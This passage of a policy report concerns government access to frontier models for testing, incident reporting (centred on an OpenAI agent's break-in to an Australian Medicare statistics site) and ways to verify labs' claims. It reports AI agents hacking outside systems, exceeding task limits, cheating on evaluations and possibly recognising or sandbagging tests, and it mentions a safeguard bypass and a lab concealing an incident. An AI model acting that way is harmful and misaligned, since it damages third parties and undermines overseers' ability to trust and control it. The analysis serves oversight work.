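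Access let Britain run this test, which no government could have run through the public interface because customers can't buy a version of Astra without safeguards. OpenAI had already rated both models as reaching its "critical" threshold for cyber risk, and according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI's results support that rating. Other governments no longer have to rely on the company's word alone.

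The NCSC used the results the same day. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British business networks unaided. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

This came too late to give readers outside the British government an early warning. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had come out two weeks before. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September.

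### How long access was missing in autumn 2026

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between two press reports. On 24 September Politico reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither date shows when AISI lost or regained access to a particular model.

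| Model | Launch in 2026 | What is known of AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved US organisations | Anthropic did not supply it; the October announcement did not mention it |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | AISI tested it before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Possibly withheld, but neither company confirmed this |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | AISI was testing it by 12 October |

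AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 for at least 23 days when Politico's story appeared. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic announced that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. If AISI got the model as soon as the Telegraph's story appeared, it had gone without it for 40 days, but it may have waited longer or never received it.

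The evidence on the models launched on 22 September is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked Politico's report to Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the companies had not replied to Kelly's questions by the time it was published. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. If the labs did withhold these three models, the reversal let AISI test them in October, too late to find faults that the labs could fix before launch.

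The request also didn't stop all of AISI's work. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, the institute published findings on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. AISI tested Astra before its release, which is hard to reconcile with the American official's claim that Washington treats every new frontier model this way, unless the American review had already finished.

Most likely, then, AISI had no access to Anthropic's most restricted model for about six weeks or more, may not have had access to three others before their release, and kept working on models it already had.

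British lobbying seems to have helped end the interruption. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan pressed for the change and credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

### How Washington can overrule a private agreement

In September the White House only made a request. In June the Commerce Department had used the law, and the effects were much wider.

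On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted model, for selected partners. On 12 June the department told the company that it needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or any foreign person, including those inside the United States, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Mondaq reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

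The department did this with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company for particular products. It had used such letters for Nvidia's chips, but, according to Mondaq, no one had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.

Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its own foreign employees also lost access. Such restrictions can therefore prevent a company from letting employees use a model they helped build. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, later challenged the restrictions in court, saying that its business suffered when its Canadian teams lost access.

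Officials said they had learned that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed by asking it to read a body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other companies' models could already do the same. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported that more than 100 security specialists had signed a letter taking a similar view. Customers abroad lost access to the models before this argument began.

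On 26 June the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* cites a source who put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 widely but Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 by late July, so its relationship with Anthropic was still useful when most foreign institutions had no access.

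These events show how a host government can block an agreement it isn't party to. An export control can make it illegal for a lab to keep its promise. A government request has much the same effect, because a lab that refuses risks offending a government that has already shown it can impose controls in an afternoon. The voluntary review that Trump set up in Executive Order 14409 gives American officials another chance to ask a lab to wait.

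Moving the testers to America would not have solved the problem. AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, but the June letter also covered foreign persons in the United States. In April 2024 the British and American governments had agreed that their institutes would test models jointly and share access to them, but that agreement didn't prevent the September request either.

### The terms to ask for

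A negotiator should try to have the access period begin when the lab's own staff start using a model, so that the agreement also covers models the lab never sells. The period must be long enough for the work. Twelve consecutive runs of Zero Energy at GPT-6 Astra's median pace would take three weeks, and testers often need to repeat a test after finding a fault in it.

The agreement should identify the exact version of the model, state which safeguards are off, and require the lab to explain how that version differs from the ones its customers and staff use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which a government tests one model and the public gets another. This can happen without bad faith, because labs keep changing a model until shortly before launch.

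Labs also change models after they have been tested. In April AISI found that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI later received an updated build of the same model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement well, but AISI concluded that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases". Labs should therefore have to report significant updates and supply them for retesting.

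A government can decide how much access to request by starting with the questions it needs answered. For most security ministries, the most useful access is to a version of the model without safeguards, together with full transcripts of each run. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score without a transcript may be misleading. The lab should also provide enough computing power for the tests, because AISI has found that raising the limit on how much a model may use changes its measured ability.

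Labs will want to review anything the testers publish. A reasonable clause would give a lab a fixed number of days to remove secrets and correct errors, but would not let it block a conclusion, as OpenAI could have blocked METR's. The clause should also name the people inside the state who may read the full findings. Anthropic refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted version of METR's November report, and on 4 December the committee's chairman, Byrne, asked for a copy in confidence (*METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). A government that settles this in advance can brief its parliament without asking the lab each time.

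Continued access is the hardest term to secure, because the lab can't promise what its host government may forbid. Unless the law prevents it, the lab can promise to report promptly when access stops, which models are affected and who ordered it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI without an explanation, according to Business Standard. The lab can also agree to let testers keep the models they already have and to resume access within a set time after any restriction ends. The outside government should seek a matching letter from Washington setting how long an American review may delay the outside government's own review. Washington might not honor the letter, but a breach would be harder to describe as routine policy.

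In return, a lab will want to know that testers can handle its unguarded model safely. In July, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with internet access, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI kept the models offline for Zero Energy and monitored them separately. A government that can't offer similar precautions should expect shallower access, and arguably shouldn't be given more.

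### Relying on goodwill

The main arguments for voluntary access are speed and depth. AISI published results on Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, while the EU, despite having an AI law, was still negotiating access months later. Labs also benefit from cooperating with good testers, who have found dozens of vulnerabilities for them. A lab that trusts its testers can show them safeguards that it would hide from a regulator looking for grounds to fine it.

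A lab faces no penalty for refusing access, and testers who need its permission to test the next model have a reason to be gentle about the last one. AISI's record offers some reassurance. On 28 September, while its access was in doubt, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But outsiders cannot check whether it has softened or dropped other findings.

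A British law could remove the lab's freedom to refuse, and would probably be worth having for that reason, but the American veto would remain. If Britain ordered a lab to supply a model and the United States ordered it to withhold the model, the lab would have to break one of the orders. It would have more reason to obey the American one, because its offices, staff and chips are mostly in the United States. It might also stop selling the model in Britain.

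Smaller governments have less to offer labs, so labs are more likely to refuse them, though some may be able to use the expertise Britain has offered to share. They can also test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that leading open models trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, and Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A small team that tests each new open model on its own country's systems would learn about dangers late, but no lab or foreign government could block the tests.

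## Learning of incidents in time to act

Testing a model in advance shows a government what the model could do to a network, but the government also needs to hear quickly when a model has actually broken into one. Australia heard about such a break-in from the developer 12 weeks late. A senator later got the government to release its emails and text messages, which show unusually clearly how the delay happened.

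### The Medicare break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for what followed, and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of its account.

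The agent had trouble finding the figures, so it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency, and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where Services Australia, which is responsible for the national health insurance scheme, publishes figures for researchers. It read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

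Most of the dates below come from the released messages, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
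| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Other accounts use different dates. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the break-in and the email because it uses the US date for the break-in (18 June) and the Australian date for the email (10 September). KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) puts the break-in on 18 July, which would make OpenAI look a month faster than it was.

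Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI knew of the break-in, and at least 29 more passed before it told Services Australia. A law that requires a lab to report an incident within a set time of learning about it can shorten only the second delay.

OpenAI missed the break-in when it happened. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company began reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs and found evidence of the break-in. No Australian agency had noticed it either. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have detected the agent and alerted staff. It has also blocked live internet access in these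 research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead, which should do more than monitoring to prevent a repeat.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had waited to notify Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Even after the extra weeks, its account was unreliable. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Eighteen days later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online. Staff who trusted the email might have left those credentials unchanged.

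The weakness in the government website also stayed open. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that it was still there, more than a month after OpenAI learned of it. Another intruder could have used it in that time.

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public reports security weaknesses, and staff checked that inbox once a day. But Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* tells people to report cyber-attacks to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and said Altman did not mention the break-in, according to Bot Mutiny.

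Services Australia then took a further 12 days to ask OpenAI for details, although the company had offered a briefing in its first email. A national contact point with staff on duty could have saved much of that time.

Australian officials also had an earlier chance to question OpenAI. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publicly described the Hugging Face incident. A government that learns of such a case can immediately ask the lab whether its agents have interacted with any systems in the country. OpenAI probably could not have answered in July, but when its reviewers found the Medicare files in August, a named official in Canberra would have been waiting for a reply.

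### Who found out first

| Case in 2026 | Event | When the developer knew | When the victim knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics website | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role by 24 July | Hugging Face |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Tests going back to April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
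| A dormant wiki | Spring | Before September | – | Early September | Reuters |

Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. The dates of the incident come largely from OpenAI's own technical report of August 2026. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the attack was over and the FBI knew about it by the time OpenAI noticed.

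Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models broke into the three organisations during misconfigured security tests. More than three months may have passed between the earliest break-in and Anthropic's announcement. To find out how long detection and notification each took, an official would have to ask Anthropic when it first noticed each break-in and when it told each victim. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

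In the wiki case, the main problem was disclosure rather than detection. OpenAI's agents took over the abandoned site in the spring. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report cited in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after outsiders reported it.

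Anthropic's case is the only one in the table in which the developer told the public first. Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it had found the attack itself. Services Australia was running what Information Age calls a dated legacy system, and governments have many such systems. A ministry with old, lightly monitored websites therefore depends more than a technology company does on the lab to search its own logs and report what it finds.

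### What the existing duties would have done

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to report incidents, and the EU's Code of Practice asks them to. The last column below gives the deadline each would have set for the Medicare case if the break-in had counted as an incident and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August.

| Rule | What counts | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Date for Medicare |
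|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | 27 August |
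| RAISE Act | Largely as in California | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 15 August |
| EU Code | Includes serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The provider becomes aware | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 15 for the serious harms listed | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 17 August |

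California's SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the agent got past Services Australia's controls, not OpenAI's. If OpenAI had reported it anyway, the report would have gone to California officials, who have no duty to pass it on to the Australian government.

The RAISE Act has the shortest of the three deadlines for this case, but it was not yet in force, and a lab could make the same argument in New York.

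The EU Code comes closest to covering the case, because a model that runs commands on a government server without permission has plainly breached the server's security. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not "serious", given Marles's description of it. It could also have argued that the Code did not cover a model it never meant to sell, or a victim outside the EU. If OpenAI had accepted that it had to report the breach, the EU would have known 24 days before the Australian government. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that reports under the Code do not go to the public.

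None of these rules would therefore have entitled Australia to an earlier warning. The Australian government would have learned of the break-in 26 days earlier if Australia had a law with New York's deadline, a definition that covered the break-in and a duty to notify the government directly. That would still have been 57 days after the break-in, because the deadline would not have started to run until OpenAI looked.

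OpenAI's voluntary rules have a similar gap. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers models that act against their instructions or intended goals. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify someone outside the company. A break-in at a foreign ministry would probably be a complex case. The six cases OpenAI published on 16 September did not include the Medicare case, although it had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

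### What a better duty would require

An incident-reporting rule that applies only after harm will miss most early warnings. In October 2025 an OpenAI model that could not find a source for an answer uploaded a file to a public hosting service and tried to cite it. In April 2026 agents working on a shared task passed files to one another by putting them on the public internet, though the task required them to use only local files. Neither case appears to have injured anyone, and OpenAI published both in September. A government that knew of both cases by May would have had evidence that models in training were using outside websites in ways nobody had authorised, weeks before one of those models entered a government server.

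The Next Web points out that the EU Code has the same gap, since the wiki episode fits none of its categories cleanly. A law could close this gap by defining incidents according to what the model did. The definition could cover any unauthorised access or attempted access to a system outside the lab, and any unapproved use of an outside site to store or exchange information. The failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare would then count.

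The law should also require labs to report an incident whatever country the victim is in, and to notify that country directly. If a lab in California reports an incident affecting Australia only to the state, the Australian government has to wait for California officials, and probably federal ones, to pass the report on, and either may have reasons to hold it. Each country can help by publishing a single address and telephone number for these notices and staffing them at all hours. If nobody acknowledges a notice within a few hours, the lab should have to call, so that the notice can't sit unread for nearly a day and a half, as OpenAI's email did.

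The first notice should be short and early. It could give the affected system, the time of the access, what the model did as far as the lab knows, and an engineer's phone number. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Early notices will contain mistakes, so the law should require updates and shouldn't punish a lab for correcting an honest error. In the Medicare case, Services Australia got a late notice that still needed correcting.

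An agency that is warned early may take a website offline over a false alarm, or spend a weekend searching for an intruder that did no damage. That disruption is minor for a statistics portal, but a hospital or power company would need enough detail in the first notice to decide whether to disconnect anything.

Employees may know of an incident that their managers have decided not to report, as some at OpenAI could have in the wiki case. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee may flag an incident, but the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. California law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. The law does not list foreign governments, so an engineer in San Francisco who reported an incident to the Australian government would be taking a personal risk.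 Australia could protect people within its borders and offer a confidential channel to those elsewhere, but it could not stop an American employer from dismissing them.

### Floods of notices, and labs that stop looking

Labs and some officials may object that strict duties would overwhelm governments with trivial reports. This could happen if the law treats every blocked action as an incident. Anthropic's monitor blocked about 20,000 actions in August, and a separate notice for each would be useless.

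Actual intrusions are much rarer, as far as anyone knows. By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. If most of those notices followed the start of its review in July, OpenAI sent roughly ten a week, and most countries would have received few or none. A government could require immediate notice when a model gets into a system, and a monthly summary of failed attempts and other near misses, with totals and a few full examples. The summary would show whether attempts were becoming more common. OpenAI's six published cases cannot show this, as the company cautions.

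The second objection is harder to answer. All three rules start the clock when the developer knows about or has confirmed an incident, so a lab can avoid having to report past incidents by not searching its old logs. OpenAI searched its logs, and Australia responded by examining whether to bring criminal charges. Another lab's lawyers could reasonably conclude that not searching would have been safer. Searching is also expensive. OpenAI told reporters it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 dedicated chips.

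OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said it would already notify Australian authorities of such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". It is easy to welcome a law before anyone has drafted it, so these statements are weak evidence of how the companies would behave under one with heavy penalties.

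A deadline does not guarantee speed. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, Services Australia notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches under a national reporting scheme. It sent 117 of those notices 50 or more days after it became aware of the breach, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29 days was shorter than any of those 117 delays.

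The better remedy is to require labs to look for incidents. A law could require them to keep the logs of agents that have live internet access, search those logs at fixed intervals for activity on outside systems, and reopen older logs after any serious incident. It could set low penalties for a lab that finds and promptly reports its own failure, and high penalties for one that destroys its logs or skips the search. OpenAI's current review goes back only to November 2025, a date the company chose itself.

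If OpenAI had been required to search its logs every month and notify the affected country within 72 hours of a finding, the Australian government would have heard about the Medicare break-in by about 22 July, seven weeks earlier than it did. This assumes that the search would have found the break-in.

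## Checking that a lab's report is true

Suppose a lab tells a foreign government that it trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, that the model passed certain tests, and that its staff use the model under certain safeguards. No single check would verify all three claims.

| What the lab declares | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations | Training logs, records of the jobs each chip ran, electricity records, and a visit to count the chips | The lab may have left out another run |
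| The model passed these tests | Results from outsiders who repeat the tests on the same version | The model may have recognised the tests, or the tests may have missed the danger |
| Staff use it under these safeguards | Logs of what the safeguards blocked and allowed, trials with planted violations, and interviews with staff | Staff may also use the model on systems that keep no logs |

The government should first require the lab to make specific claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove. The phrase "these safeguards" is also too vague to check. Inspectors could do very little with a statement that the lab monitors its agents closely, but they could check a statement that, since 1 March, a monitor has reviewed every agent action on the lab's internal platforms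 before it took effect.

### Counting the operations

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the model's parameter count, which is in its files, and the token count, which is in the training log. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 1.1 trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (1.1 × 10¹²) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The result is approximate, because some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and because labs keep training a model after the main run.

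This estimate could show that a lab understated the size of the run, but it could not reveal a second model. To look for one, inspectors need compute accounting, in which they compare the calculations a lab's chips could have performed with those the lab has declared.

Assume the lab has 100,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the inspectors are checking a period of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If every chip ran at its rated speed the whole time, they would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Real chips do far less, because they wait for data, break down and stand idle between jobs. If they averaged 40% of their rated speed, they performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

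The declared run accounts for 2 × 10²⁶ of these, which leaves 1.1 × 10²⁶ to explain. That is above the 10²⁶ threshold at which California's SB 53 applies to a developer, and it equals 32 days of work by all 100,000 chips. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 40%.

| Assumed rate of use | Operations the chips performed | Left after the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | None; the chips could not have finished the declared run |
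| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

The remainder exceeds 10²⁶ if the rate is above about 38.6%. Inspectors who assumed 40% would therefore conclude that the lab could have done a second reportable run, but those who assumed 38% would not. If good records showed a rate of only 25%, the lab must have used chips it had not mentioned or declared the wrong figure.

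So inspectors shouldn't borrow a typical rate from elsewhere when they could work one out from the lab's records. If the logs show that the declared run occupied 60,000 chips for all 90 days, those chips averaged 43% of their rated speed. The other 40,000 may have run at quite a different rate, since answering customers' questions uses chips differently from training. Inspectors also need to check the rated speed, because many AI chips perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A lab that quoted the 16-bit speed but trained in 8-bit would have about twice the capacity the inspectors had assumed.

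### What the remainder could be

Most labs would have a remainder even if they had hidden nothing, because they also use chips to serve customers, run small experiments, produce training data and repeat failed runs. In the example, 25,000 chips serving customers at the 40% rate would account for almost 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 11,000 chips running experiments would account for the rest. The mix of uses can also change within days, as OpenAI found in August when other models took up most of the computing power freed by its restrictions on Astra.

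The remainder is therefore a reason to ask for more records. A small remainder doesn't clear the lab either. A run may begin in one accounting period and end in the next, so inspectors have to carry unexplained operations forward. Several smaller jobs may also add up to one large model, and the calculation leaves out any chips at sites the inspectors don't know about.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes how a lab could account for what its chips did. Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. A data centre keeps a registry of the jobs its chips ran, and inspectors verify the entries. They can do this by rerunning part of a job in another data centre that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

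The inspectors would not have to rerun much. Suppose a lab had recorded a secret run of 10²⁶ operations as customer service. About a third of the 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in the registry would then be falsely labeled. If inspectors drew ten random samples, with every operation equally likely to be chosen, they would have about a 98% chance of drawing at least one falsely labeled operation. If only 1% of the operations were falsely labeled, they would need around 300 samples for a 95% chance.

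This assumes that inspectors recognise a false entry when they rerun it, which is much harder than drawing the sample. Running the same job twice doesn't always give exactly the same output. An operator determined to cheat might also prepare data or code to pass the check, and detecting that is an open research problem.

### Which tools are ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers the same ground in more technical detail. It examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI work that takes thousands of chips and several months. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, has not been formally peer reviewed, and draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier studies.

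The paper separates declared uses of chips from undeclared ones. For declared uses, inspectors must confirm that the lab produced the model the way it says it did and that the model has the properties the lab claims. For undeclared uses, they must account for all the work at known data centres and then look for hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification, which are the first six rows of the table below. The last three rows come from Scher and Thiergart.

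| Method | What it checks | Access it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data a chip used | Chips that both sides trust; the lab may have to replace insecure ones | Some features are common, but using them for verification is still research |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared job | Equipment inside the data centre | Research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
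| Power meters and other sensors, with partial reruns | Whether declared jobs are real and add up to the expected total | Sensors in the data centre and a separate trusted cluster | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any part of a declaration | A protected way for staff to report | Ready |
| Interviews | Any part of a declaration | Staff who are free to talk | Ready |
| National intelligence | Any part of a declaration | No cooperation from the lab | In use, but hard for other countries to verify |
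| Physical inspection | How many chips there are, and whether they stay in place | Entry to the data centre, and cameras | Ready where the operator agrees |
| Secure areas on chips for running tests | Whether the model tested is the one in use | Chips that run only code both sides have approved | Basic versions were close in 2024, but may not withstand attack by a state |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Whether the chips could join a large training run | Physical access, but no sight of the code | Probably needs only small changes to existing equipment |

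A power meter can help inspectors estimate how much computation the chips are doing in total. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell from power alone whether the chips are training a model or serving customers if the operator wants to hide it. Even estimating the total requires a reliable way to convert power into operations. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with estimating the rate of use, which determined the result in the example above.

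The papers also disagree about how useful people are as a source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. For a large training run at a commercial lab, Scher and Thiergart's view seems reasonable, since many employees would have to know about the run and some would change jobs each year. A small team working on one secret model would be harder to uncover this way.

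The schemes in both papers are designed to check on states, which are harder to check than companies because they can use their police and intelligence services to hide a project. A ministry checking on a lab in California has an easier technical problem. But its legal position is worse, because the schemes assume that governments have agreed to let one another's inspectors in, and the United States has made no such agreement about its labs.

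Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. A government that can win a concession from a lab should therefore ask for registry extracts, interviews and a visit now, since better chips may take years. It should also settle in advance what a refusal would mean, because without an agreed rule, a lab that refuses access has only declined a request. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, inspectors can presume that a state which won't cooperate has something to hide.

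Labs have good reasons to be wary of this equipment. A device that reads traffic between chips might help a thief copy the model, and a system that can verify what every large data centre is doing could give whoever controls it a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides vet the devices and that several parties approve any enforcement.

### Repeating the tests

To confirm that a model passed its tests, an outside team has to rerun them on the same version. The lab can help by computing a cryptographic hash of the model's weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one weight. Testers can compare the hash of the copy they received with the hash of the model staff are using, without either side handing over the weights. They still need some assurance that the second hash is genuine, which the secure areas in the table are meant to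 provide.

The testers also need the original settings. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. The company said that existing safety tests can be hard to reproduce, and that reordering the answers or switching from multiple-choice to open questions may change a score. It advised developers to document their settings so that others can repeat the work. A ministry whose result differs from the lab's should compare the two set-ups before accusing the lab of lying.

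If the two scores match, the lab reported its result correctly, but the model may still be unsafe. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers believe. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the lab's and the government's testers would then record the same misleadingly low score. More realistic tests help a little. Records of what the model did in the lab's ordinary work would probably help more, because a model has less reason to suspect a test there, but only the lab can supply them.

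A lab can also report its results correctly but conclude more than they support. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risk from automated research. The company had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions, and thought the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. For its assessment, METR had the draft of an internal review and written answers to more than two dozen questions. Repeating a test would not have revealed the problem, because the weakness was in the argument.

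### Checking safeguards on internal use

A safeguard can fail because it doesn't work, or because nobody turned it on for some of the lab's systems. Trials with planted violations can show whether it works. METR's *Featured Research* page lists a March 2026 exercise in attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents, so at least one lab has allowed something close to this.

Checking whether the safeguard covers every system is harder, because the lab usually decides which logs to hand over. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data,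 so the original plan would have left them with an incomplete record for their report.

Inspectors therefore need the right to return, and ideally a second record to compare with the lab's own, which could be the chip registry from compute accounting. If the registry shows that agents ran on 5,000 chips over a weekend and the lab has transcripts for only half of that work, inspectors know to ask about the other half.

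Interviews can fill some gaps, since engineers know which rules their colleagues ignore. But an engineer is unlikely to name those rules with a manager in the room. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. According to Reuters, one measure that labs and evaluators were discussing in October would have lab employees observe evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks of trade secrets, but it would make interviews much less useful if it applied to them too.

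### Evaluators who work inside the lab

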